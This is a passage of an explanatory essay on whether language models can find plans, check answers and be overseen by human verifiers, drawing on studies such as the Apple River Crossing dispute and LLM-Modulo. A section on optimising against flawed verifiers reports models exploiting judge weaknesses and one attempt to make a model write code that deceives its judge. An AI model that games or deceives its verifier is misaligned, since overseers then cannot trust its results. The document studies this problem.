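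The evidence that frontier models can find plans is therefore much clearer than the evidence that they can recognise impossible goals, partly because test programs are usually built to check plans. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, an October 2026 study of block-stacking and deliveries, includes instructions for unsolvable problems in its prompt. But the checker it describes only tests whether a plan is valid, so the checker could not confirm a claim that no plan exists.

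### The River Crossing dispute

In June 2025, a test caused a public argument because the researchers had included impossible goals by mistake. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and other researchers at Apple, tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, which the researchers called a collapse.

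In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river by boat. The boat cannot cross empty, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. The Apple researchers used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for larger groups, but six or more pairs cannot all cross with a three-person boat. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Alex Lawsen, pointed this out within days. The reply listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author, and Lawsen later explained that it had started as a joke, but its objection was correct.

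We can prove it with an inductive set. First, if there are agents on both banks, every actor must be on the same bank as their own agent, so each bank contains only complete pairs. Now consider all permitted states in which the starting bank has:

- at least four agents, if the boat is there;
- at least three agents, if the boat is on the far bank.

The start belongs to this set because all the agents and the boat are on the starting bank. The goal does not, because it leaves no agents there. It remains to show that no crossing leaves the set:

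- If the boat sets out while all the agents are on the starting bank, it can take at most three. With six or more pairs, at least three agents stay behind.
- If the boat sets out while at least four agents are there but others have already crossed, both banks have agents before and after the crossing. Both banks must therefore contain complete pairs each time, so the boat can carry only complete pairs. It has room for one, and at least three agents stay behind.
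- If the boat returns while at least four agents are on the starting bank, there are still at least four afterwards.
- If the boat returns while exactly three agents are there, at least one more must come back with it. Otherwise it would bring back only actors and separate them from their agents, while both banks still had agents.

The argument fails for five pairs, because three agents can leave and only two remain. Five pairs can in fact cross.

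The Apple researchers' program checked proposed crossings and correctly rejected every plan for six pairs, but the researchers mistakenly counted these rejections as failures by the models. A model that replied with the proof above would also have scored zero.

Some of the failures were on puzzles that can be solved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two, which takes 11 crossings. The same model could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves.

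In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the River Crossing test with solvable puzzles and found that models easily solved ones with over 100 pairs. By the proof above, those boats must have held at least four people, so a simple recipe works: take two pairs across, bring one back, and repeat. This takes 197 crossings for a hundred pairs, but it is simpler than moving three pairs with a boat for two, which requires a less obvious order of crossings. The number of pairs or moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

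Lawsen also objected that long Tower of Hanoi solutions did not fit within the models' output limit. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and fifteen discs need 32,767 moves, so even two tokens per move would be too many. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves, models could write one. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models began to fail at around eight discs, whose 255-move solution fits easily within the limit. So the Apple researchers had found a real weakness of early-2025 models in carrying out long procedures, but their River Crossing results for six or more pairs were not evidence of it.

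Armony and colleagues criticise the Apple study for a different reason. The study also looked at the models' intermediate steps, but it marked each step only as right or wrong, so it could not show how close a failed answer was to a correct one.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

An unreliable planner can still be useful if a sound verifier checks its plans. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a loop in which a language model suggests plans and other programs, called critics, decide whether to accept them:

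1. The model reads the task and proposes a plan.
2. If necessary, the model or another program rewrites the plan in the formats that the critics use.
3. Each critic checks the plan. "Hard" critics such as VAL test whether it is correct, and "soft" critics judge matters such as style.
4. If all the hard critics accept, the loop can return the plan.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt. It may report only that the plan failed, or also name one mistake or all of them.
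6. The model proposes another plan, and the loop continues until it succeeds or reaches a limit.

In the earlier three-block task, the model might first propose moving A while C is still on it. After VAL rejects that plan, the model's next one might omit moving B onto C. After a second rejection, it might propose the valid three-move plan.

In tests with models from 2023, the loop solved 82% of block-stacking tasks and 70% of delivery tasks within 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved about a third of the block-stacking tasks at its first attempt. If every round had independently had that same chance of success, 15 rounds would have solved 99.8% of them, so the failures must have been concentrated in tasks where the model kept producing bad plans. When the names in the block-stacking tasks were disguised, the loop solved only about 10%, because the model rarely produced anything close to a valid plan.

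The loop also helped with travel plans that had to respect a budget and other wishes. The best earlier method with GPT-3.5-Turbo met all the requirements only 0.7% of the time. Kambhampati and colleagues report about six times the baseline performance with automated critics and at most 10 rounds.

Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan by themselves, but the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro make that claim hard to defend as it stands. Their case for external critics has held up better, because even the newest models return some invalid plans. They also argued that a model should not be its own hard critic. Whether they are right about that depends on how well models check answers.

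The loop is sound as long as its hard critics are sound and have a correct description of the task. It is not complete, because it can return a plan only if the model proposes one. On an unsolvable task, it rejects every suggestion until it reaches its limit, but it might do the same on a solvable task that the model fails to solve. To show that a task is unsolvable, the model would have to propose a certificate of unsolvability, and the loop would need a critic that can check it.

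### Letting models write the planner

In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues recommend asking language models to write planning programs instead of individual plans. People can test and correct such a program once, then run it on many tasks with little computation. The model might write code that lists the possible next states and recognises the goal, so that an ordinary search algorithm can find a plan. It might also translate an English description into PDDL for an existing planner, or write a program that solves every task of one kind directly.

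This could also help with impossible goals, because a planner that has explored every reachable state can report that there is no plan. But that report may be wrong if the code or description that the model wrote doesn't match the real rules. If the model includes an action that the rules forbid, the planner may return an invalid plan, which VAL can catch by checking it against the real rules. VAL can't catch the error when the model leaves out an allowed action and the planner reports that a reachable goal is impossible, because there is no plan to check.

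Models can also make the opposite mistake and turn an impossible request into a goal that looks reasonable. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) reports that models wrote formal goals even when the request was unachievable or could not be expressed in PDDL. To discourage this, the researchers added examples of such requests to the prompt. If the translated goal is easier than the original, a planner can return a valid plan for something the user did not ask for.

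## Do language models check answers better than they find them?

In the LLM-Modulo loop, programs such as VAL make the final decision on a plan. No such program exists for most questions people ask language models, so developers often ask a model to judge the answers, sometimes the same model that wrote them. This helps only if models recognise right answers more reliably than they produce them.

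### How researchers measure the gap

The generation–verification gap is the difference between these two abilities. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines it by comparing two accuracies:

- Generation accuracy is the probability that a single answer from the model is right.
- Verification accuracy is the probability of ending up with a right answer when the model writes n answers and a verifier picks one of them.

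The gap between checking and finding answers is positive if the answer a verifier picks from several of a model's attempts is right more often than a single attempt. For example, if a model's single attempts are right 40% of the time, and the verifier's pick from ten attempts is right 55% of the time, the gap is 15 percentage points. The verifier can be another model, the same model, or a simple rule such as taking the most common answer.

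Other studies show a verifier one answer at a time and count how often it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. We can't compare these rates directly with generation accuracy, because random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no verdicts right but almost never answers an open question correctly. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) therefore subtracts the score a verifier would get by always giving the more common verdict. If nine in ten proposed answers are right, a verifier that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, so only accuracy above 90% counts.

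The result also depends on how researchers ask the model for its verdict. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports relative gaps on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. One way of asking gave a gap of 7.46% for a Qwen-1.5 model with 7 billion parameters but −6.09% for the 14-billion-parameter version, so selecting answers by the larger model's own judgement made the results worse. Another way of asking gave the larger model a gap of 1.69%.

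### Why complexity theory does not guarantee a gap

A verifier in complexity theory follows fixed steps, such as testing each action of a plan in order. A language model given the same plan and rules doesn't have to follow those steps, and its verdict may depend on whether the plan resembles valid plans in its training data. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) argue that if models work mostly by approximate retrieval of this kind, a task's complexity should have little to do with how well they check answers to it.

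In one test, GPT-4 was shown arithmetic expressions that all equal 24 and asked whether each one did. It calculated the value as 24 for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% as correct, so in some cases it calculated 24 and still gave the wrong verdict.

Many answers also come without a certificate. If the answer to a mathematics question is just "42", a verifier may have to solve the problem again to check it, which makes checking no easier than solving. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that models often check answers this way, writing their own solution and comparing the results. In 39.1% of the cases where a verifier rejected a right answer to a hard problem, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake.

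*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument on the other side. A very shallow circuit can check a path through a network, while finding a path can require a deeper circuit. Even a small language model could therefore represent a good path checker. But this doesn't show that training produces one, or that the model uses it when asked for a verdict.

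### One right answer in fifty

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts are all wrong is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one is right is about 87%. If any attempt is right, a perfect verifier will identify it. Levin's universal search relies on the same principle, except that it tries every program instead of sampling from a model.

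Now suppose the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. On average, 2 of the 100 answers are right and 98 are wrong. The verifier accepts 1.9 of the right answers and 4.9 of the wrong ones, so about 28% of the accepted answers (1.9/6.8) are right. Taking more samples doesn't change this share, because the numbers of right and wrong accepted answers grow in proportion.

In general, if the model is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the proportion of accepted answers that are right is

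pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With p = 2% and t = 95%, f would have to fall to about 0.1% before 95% of the accepted answers were right. Rejecting right answers matters much less. A verifier that accepted half of the right answers and no wrong ones would still find a right answer in 63% of batches of 100 answers.

We could also run the verifier twice on each answer and keep only the answers that pass both times. If its errors were independent, wrong answers would pass 0.25% of the time, and the share of accepted answers that are right would rise from 28% to 88%. But a model that misses a mistake once may well miss it again.

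### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on four tasks, with 100 instances of each. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring means assigning a limited number of colours to the points of a network so that no two linked points share one. The other two tasks were block-stacking with ordinary names and block-stacking with disguised names.

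In the self-critique loop, GPT-4 proposed an answer, then judged it in response to a separate request. If it rejected the answer, its criticism went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, a sound program judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of instances solved. In the last two columns, GPT-4 received the same prompt each time, without feedback, and the program picked out a correct answer if there was one.

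| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Program reports only "wrong" | Program names the first error | 15 samples, no feedback | 25 samples, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Block-stacking | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Block-stacking, disguised | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique made the results worse on three of the four tasks. In a separate test of GPT-4 as a verifier, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. It judged 72.4% of all 500 colourings correctly, but rejecting every colouring would have scored 76.4%, because 382 were incorrect. In the self-critique loop, a verifier like this rejects correct answers and triggers new attempts until time runs out.

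Stechly and colleagues conclude that the details of the feedback matter little and that most of the improvement comes from having many guesses and a sound verifier. Three of the rows fit this conclusion. In ordinary block-stacking, however, naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, a rate that repeated sampling did not match.

The sampling results also show why the 87% in the earlier example can be too high. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 15 samples would solve 54% of the Game of 24 puzzles, but in practice they solved only 28%. As in the LLM-Modulo tests, the failures were concentrated in certain instances, where more samples hardly help.

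### Checking proofs from frontier models

GPT-4's failures date from before models learned to reason at length. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on the harder task of finding mistakes in proofs written by some of the strongest models of 2025. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to solve 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts then spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier error. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

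The researchers then asked 29 models to grade the same steps. They scored each one by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct steps it accepted and the share of incorrect steps it caught. A model that accepted everything would score 50%. GPT-5 did best with 86.5%. Pandit and colleagues also report a second kind of average, and from the two we can work out the separate rates for four other models:

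| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% |

The weaker verifiers approved almost everything, the opposite of GPT-4's failure on graph colouring. In one case, the verifier, an open model from ByteDance, accepted a claim that two polynomials were identical when the solution showed only that they were equal at one point. A human grader noticed the error.

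Pandit and colleagues also tested whether verifying is easier than solving by having each of the three models that had written the proofs grade its own steps. On nearly every problem, each model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a reason for optimism.

The comparison is less demanding than it sounds. Suppose a model wrote 10 steps, 6 of them correct. If it marked all 10 correct, it would agree with the human graders on 6, matching its score as a solver. To beat that score, it only has to reject more incorrect steps than correct ones. So the result shows that the models could recognise some of their own mistakes, but might still miss most of them.

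Giving a verifier more time to reason helped. The balanced score of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over several quick verdicts made almost no difference for the smaller gpt-oss-20B. We would expect this if the quick verdicts tend to share the same mistakes.

### Which mistakes a verifier misses

Zhou and colleagues studied what makes an answer hard to check. They gave 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning to 15 models, 14 of which were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model then judged answers from all 15. They counted a question as hard if few of the models could answer it correctly.

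Verifiers accepted more of the right answers on easier questions. Their ability to catch wrong answers did not vary consistently with difficulty, but it depended strongly on which model had written the answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious errors, while strong ones tend to make a mistake early on, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

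A verifier that rejects only 17% of wrong answers adds little. Suppose a strong model is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 95% of its right answers and 83% of its wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then 0.57/(0.57 + 0.332), or about 63%.

Verifiers that could solve more problems were generally better at checking answers. On questions of medium difficulty, checking ability rose almost linearly with solving ability, but on hard mathematics questions, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, however good the verifier was at solving problems.

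Verification therefore helped weaker models most. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than the smaller Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o filtered the answers from both, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. When strong models produced the answers, replacing a small verifier with GPT-4o made little difference, because both verifiers missed most of the errors.

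### Recognising facts and recalling them

The gap for facts has a different cause. If someone asks a model whether a basketball game ended 97–95, the score contains no evidence to check, so the model can only compare it with what it absorbed during training. Davidson and colleagues therefore distinguish factual gaps from computational ones, which stem from P versus NP, and aesthetic ones, such as when a model prefers a text that is better than any it can write.

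One study trained eight open models on paraphrases of 150 invented facts, such as cures for imaginary diseases, to control what the models had seen. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy.

Next, the researchers changed the answers in the training sentences. The models switched to giving the new answers but still accepted the old ones. Only one of two conflicting answers can be right, so a sound verifier would never accept both.

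GPT 5.4 showed a similar gap on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice proposes the right score and Bob a wrong one. If the model's mistakes on the two questions are independent, it accepts only Alice's score with probability 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%, and only Bob's with probability 0.20 × 0.12, or about 2%. Otherwise, it accepts both or neither. This improves on asking for the score directly, but someone has to propose the right score first.

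More reasoning did not close the gap. A model that has half forgotten a score cannot work it out from first principles.

### Writing well without understanding

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, seem to have found that language models write answers better than they check them. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. On 10 of them, at least one model beat humans at writing a good response but lost to them at picking the right response from a list. GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the alternatives were clearly off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

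This does not directly contradict the other studies, because West and colleagues compared models with people, not each model's two abilities with each other. A model can be better at choosing than at writing and still choose less well than a person. In the image tests by West and colleagues, the models were less accurate at generating than at choosing.

Summarising also differs from the sum problem because many different summaries are acceptable. A writer can produce any of them and avoid details that are hard to get right, but someone choosing between summaries must deal with whatever errors they contain, including ones the writer would never have made. In the sum problem, every solution has to pass the same exact test. We should therefore expect models to check answers better than they find them mainly where acceptable answers are rare and a definite procedure can recognise them.

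### How a verifier improves the solver

So far the verifier has only chosen among a model's answers. Developers can also use its verdicts to train the model, a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards:

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem.
2. A program checks each one, for example by comparing the final answer with a known answer or by running tests on computer code.
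3. Training makes the solutions that passed more likely and the others less likely.
4. The process continues with more problems.

Suppose the odds of a right answer start at 2 to 98 and each round of training doubles them. After six rounds they are 128 to 98, so the model is right 57% of the time. After ten, it is right 95% of the time, so it usually finds in one attempt an answer that previously took many attempts and a verifier.

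The method needs some successes to start from. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a thousand samples will almost always contain no correct solution to reinforce. Developers can start with easier problems of the same kind, but the model then has to apply what it learns to the hard ones.

The verifier's mistakes also limit how accurate training can make the model. Suppose the earlier verifier, which accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Training can then teach the model to write only answers that pass. But it rewards all accepted answers equally, right or wrong, so if the ratio of right to wrong among them stays the same, accuracy stops rising at 28%.

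Pandit and colleagues note that models sometimes reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Checking only the final answer rewards that reasoning too. A proof has no short final answer to compare, so training on proofs requires a verifier that can judge the steps.

### Verifier's law

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily its results can be verified. He gives five conditions that make a task suitable:

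- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable to verify: many solutions can be checked at once.
- Low noise: the check agrees closely with the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: solutions to the same problem can be ranked from better to worse.

Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best ones. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with side length 1. A program can quickly measure any proposed arrangement, and even a slightly smaller outer hexagon counts as progress.

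Some tasks don't meet these conditions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. It is easy to propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei adds that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests for a program, can make checking easier.

His evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions. But he also says benchmarks that fail those conditions tend not to become popular, which leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. The pattern could therefore partly reflect which tasks researchers chose to measure.

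Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is easy to verify and possible to solve. Factoring a 617-digit RSA number shows why the qualifier "possible to solve" matters. The task meets the first four conditions, since a program can check two proposed factors in an instant, but it fails the fifth because a wrong guess gives no sign of how close it was. If factoring is as hard as most researchers have assumed, a perfect verifier won't be enough to train a model to do it.

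### Optimising against a flawed verifier

The "low noise" condition becomes more important the harder a system searches. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, start with a simple model in which each answer has a true quality G and the verifier gives it a score P. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ, so that

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is random noise unrelated to the score. If we draw N answers and keep the one with the highest score, we select for P but not for Z. The expected quality is therefore ρ times what a perfect verifier would achieve. With ρ = 0.5, we get half the benefit, but more samples still improve the result.

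This model assumes that the verifier's errors are ordinary noise. The outcome changes if some wrong answers score higher than any right one. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are right, and 0.1% are wrong but get the top score because they exploit a weakness in the verifier. The verifier ranks all other answers correctly. The table shows how often the highest-scoring answer is right.

| Samples | Perfect verifier | Verifier with the weakness |
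|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 18% |
| 100 | 87% | 79% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 37% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 0.7% |

The flaw is hard to see in a few samples, and someone who tested this verifier on a hundred random answers would probably miss it. But a search through thousands of samples almost always finds an answer that exploits it.

Reddy and Karmakar observed a similar rise and fall in a small experiment. The task was to find a short program, built from six operations such as "double" and "square", that turned given inputs into given outputs. One verifier ran the programs, while the other had learned from 1,000 examples to estimate a program's quality based on which operations it contained. When the first verifier chose from 2,048 candidates, its picks matched 83% of the outputs on average. The learned verifier's picks were most accurate when it chose from around 512 candidates. With 2,048,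 they matched 10% of the outputs, close to the 8% for a random pick, although the scores the verifier gave its picks had kept rising.

In a larger version of the experiment, the true score levelled off instead of falling, so a collapse is not inevitable. Language models judging computer code also became less reliable as the number of candidates grew, though a stronger judge remained more reliable. The researchers then asked a model to write code that would deceive the judge, but the model failed. Selecting the highest-scoring honest attempts was enough to produce solutions that the judge greatly overrated, so a verifier can be misled even when nobody is trying to mislead it.

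Training creates the same pressure as selection. When Reddy and Karmakar trained a model against a fixed learned judge, the judge's scores for the model rose while its real test results fell by 90%. Regularly updating the judge with a small share of real results kept performance six times as high as with the fixed judge. Reddy and Karmakar describe the experiments as small-scale tests of the mechanism, so the effect sizes may not carry over to frontier models.

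### When the two abilities converge

A model can also train on its own verdicts, without any outside check. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* uses majority vote to measure the gap between checking answers and finding them. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer is usually the most common one, and training on that answer improves the model. But once the model always gives the same answer to a question, every sample matches the majority, so the vote provides no further guidance even if that answer is wrong.

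Feng and colleagues used several models instead of one. The models answered in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and each then trained on its own answer. For all but the last model, the training step was smaller if the model's answer already helped to predict the final answer, and larger if it did not. In most cases, the best judge of a model's answers had been one of the other models, so the models could gain from working together. For models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, while the gap between checking and finding answers shrank by 26% to 40%. The gains levelled off as training continued.

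To explain the improvement, they describe a model's ability by a number s and the strength of the group's judgement by v, both between 0 and 1. While v is greater than s, the model improves at the rate

ds/dt = α(1 − s)(v − s),

where α sets the speed. If v stays fixed, s rises towards v and the improvement dies away.

In their full model, v also rises, at a rate proportional to (1 − v) times the best solver's ability. If any solver has some ability, this drives v to 1, and every s with it. Taken literally, the equations predict that a group of models could reach perfect accuracy by training together without any outside check. The experiments do not support that prediction, and when all the models share a mistake, nothing in the training supplies the information needed to correct it.

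A program that runs code or checks a plan does not have this limit. Its results stay just as reliable as the model improves, so it can keep correcting the model long after the model's checks of its own answers no longer help.

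## Can a person verify a plan that a capable system fails to find?

A program such as VAL can check a plan only after someone has written the task in a form it can read. For many plans nobody has done this, and a person has to decide whether to accept them. That person may be much worse at planning than the system that failed. The claim that they can verify the plan anyway rests on four premises:

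- Length: a plan exists, and it is short enough for the person to read.
- Actions: the person knows when each action is possible and what it changes.
- Goal: the person has a test that decides whether the final state meets the goal.
- Supplier: the plan comes from someone or something other than the failing system.

When all four hold, the person can check the plan step by step, as VAL would, however hard it was to find.

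### Where the plan comes from

A valid plan proves that the problem has a solution, so the system's failure must have another explanation. What else we can infer about the system depends on where the plan came from.

The person who built a puzzle may have started from its solution and worked backwards, as when someone scrambles a solved cube. A system that fails to solve the puzzle has then missed a solution that exists, but the builder might have missed it too if given only the puzzle.

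Another solver may suit the task better. GPT-5 and the classical planner LAMA, for example, each solved tasks that the other missed. A failure by either may have more to do with its method than with the difficulty of the task.

The plan may also come from the same system with more time or more attempts, so "fails to find" means little unless researchers state the limits on time, memory and attempts. A language model may write a valid plan in one of a hundred attempts but submit an invalid one, in which case it can find plans but needs a better way to recognise them.

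If a person solves one puzzle through insight after the system fails, that is weak evidence that people have an ability the system lacks, because people tend to talk about the puzzles they solved. A fair comparison needs a set of tasks chosen before either the person or the system tries them.

### A 40-step puzzle plan

A person can verify some plans that a capable system fails to find. OpenAI's o1-preview usually failed to find block-stacking plans of 20 to 40 moves, but someone with a set of wooden blocks could carry out a 40-move plan in a few minutes and see whether it builds the right towers.

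But people make mistakes. Suppose a reader has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step, independently of the others. A valid 40-step plan passes only if the reader accepts every step, which happens with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. For a 200-step plan, the probability is about 13%.

Readers also miss faults. If they overlook a faulty step 10% of the time and accept a sound step 99% of the time, a 40-step plan with one fault passes with probability 0.1 × 0.99³⁹, or about 6.8%. The table shows the effect of adding a second reader if the two readers' mistakes are independent.

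| Procedure | A sound plan passes | A plan with one faulty step passes |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 67% | 6.8% |
| Two readers, and both must accept | 45% | 0.5% |
| Two readers, and one acceptance is enough | 89% | 13% |
| A second reader rechecks only the steps that the first rejected | 99.6% | 19% |
| Two readers, and someone correctly settles every objection | 100% | 1% |

A second opinion alone reduces one kind of mistake, either accepting a faulty plan or rejecting a sound one, but increases the other. Settling objections reduces both, and this is easy in a puzzle. If a reader rejects move 12 because block C is on block A, the objection concerns one state and one rule, so anybody can look at that state to see whether it is right. If it is, that one step shows the plan is faulty, without the check of all 40 steps needed to show that it is sound.

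The readers' mistakes are not independent if both misunderstand the same rule. A reader can also lose track of one block and then misjudge every later move. Writing down the state after each move limits the effect of such an error, because another reader can then check any move without following the earlier ones.

How far to trust an accepted plan also depends on how often the supplier is right, as with answers from a language model. If one in 50 supplied plans is sound and the rest have one fault each, only 17% of the plans that a single reader accepts are sound. If two readers check each plan and any objections are settled, 67% of the accepted plans are sound.

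### How accurately people check proofs and code

The error rates of 1% and 10% are only examples. Researchers have measured how accurately people check proofs and computer code, which takes more judgement than checking moves in a puzzle.

For one of the largest collections of graded proofs, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges mark 5,062 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

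(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p ≈ 5%. If the mistakes were really independent, two judges who agreed would both be wrong only about 0.3% of the time. But most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error, and when both judges overlook the same error, they count as agreeing. The true error rate may therefore be higher. The judges also had help, including official solutions for some problems and, after the first few hundred proofs, a language model's list of possible flaws.

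Experts can agree less on more advanced material. For *GTBench* (2026), experts graded proofs in graduate-level graph theory. Pairs of them scored between 0.48 and 0.77 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed partly because they interpreted the boundaries for partial credit differently. Judges for the Open Proof Corpus would score about 0.80, assuming that 43% of the proofs graded twice were correct, as in the whole collection.

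Careful code inspection can find most known defects. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes a study of an IBM system in which inspections found 38 defects per thousand lines, while tests of individual parts found 8. Inspections found 82% of all detected defects, though that total excludes defects nobody noticed.

Everyday code review is usually lighter. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human reviewers with AI agents, cites research at Microsoft finding that reviews seldom catch deep logic errors. It also cites a study in which most comments concerned style, small improvements and the author's intent.

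Attention can fade during a review. *First Come First Served* (2022) reports an experiment in which reviewers found one planted defect 34 times when its file came first and 18 times when it came last. The results for a second defect were inconclusive. Two people checking a long plan could therefore start at different points, if someone has written down the intermediate states.

A second reader can also be a machine. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) compares AI review agents with people on a set of bugs. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged into the main program, and the other half were found only later. The choice of bugs therefore fixes the human score at 50%.

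The best agent, based on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, people and the agent found 82.1% of all the bugs. If the agent's misses were independent of people's, they would have found about 86%, so some bugs are hard for both.

Adding up separate findings is different from letting a person work from the machine's review. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 developers do 72 reviews. The developers worked alone in some reviews, started from GPT-4's comments in others, and in the rest received a list of every planted problem, which the researchers presented as machine-written.

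When reviewing code, developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 had identified and looked mostly at the places it had mentioned. They found more minor problems than when they worked alone, but no more serious ones. Even the complete list saved no time, because they still had to check each comment against the code. A second reader who starts from the first reader's notes is therefore unlikely to check the work independently.

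### A logistics plan with an imperfect model

Suppose three lorries must deliver parcels to a dozen towns, and the plan again has 40 steps. A reader can confirm that every parcel is on board before its lorry leaves and that no lorry is overloaded. But the reader knows what the actions do only from a model, which may list a drive as two hours when it sometimes takes three.

If each step independently goes as the model predicts 99% of the time, a 40-step plan that is valid in the model works in practice with probability 0.99⁴⁰, again 67%. A second reader doesn't raise this probability, because both readers check the plan against the same model. More accurate travel times or slack in the timetable would help. If slack raises each step's reliability to 99.9%, the plan works 96% of the time.

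An error in the model can also rule out good plans. A driver may know a road that is missing from the map and propose a route that no planner could find with that map. A program using the map would reject the route, but the driver would be right to accept it. The system fails here because its description of the task is incomplete, so a better search would not help.

A trial run can show that a model is wrong without showing which part is wrong. A comment under the AI safety researcher John Wentworth's 2024 essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes an expensive one-off project in which 100 workers each make one part. If the product fails, a worker can't tell whether their own part caused the failure. A delivery company can find where a delivery went wrong by scanning parcels at every stop.

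Some effects take too long to observe. In his 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, discussed a hypothetical drug that an AI system designs by predicting biological processes it can't explain to people. People could not tell whether the drug was safe without trials, and the trials would miss side effects that appear very slowly.

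### A research or policy plan

A plan to reduce child poverty, or to show that a new AI system is safe to release, may have clear steps but an unclear goal. People may disagree about what counts as success, and may be unable to measure what they care about.

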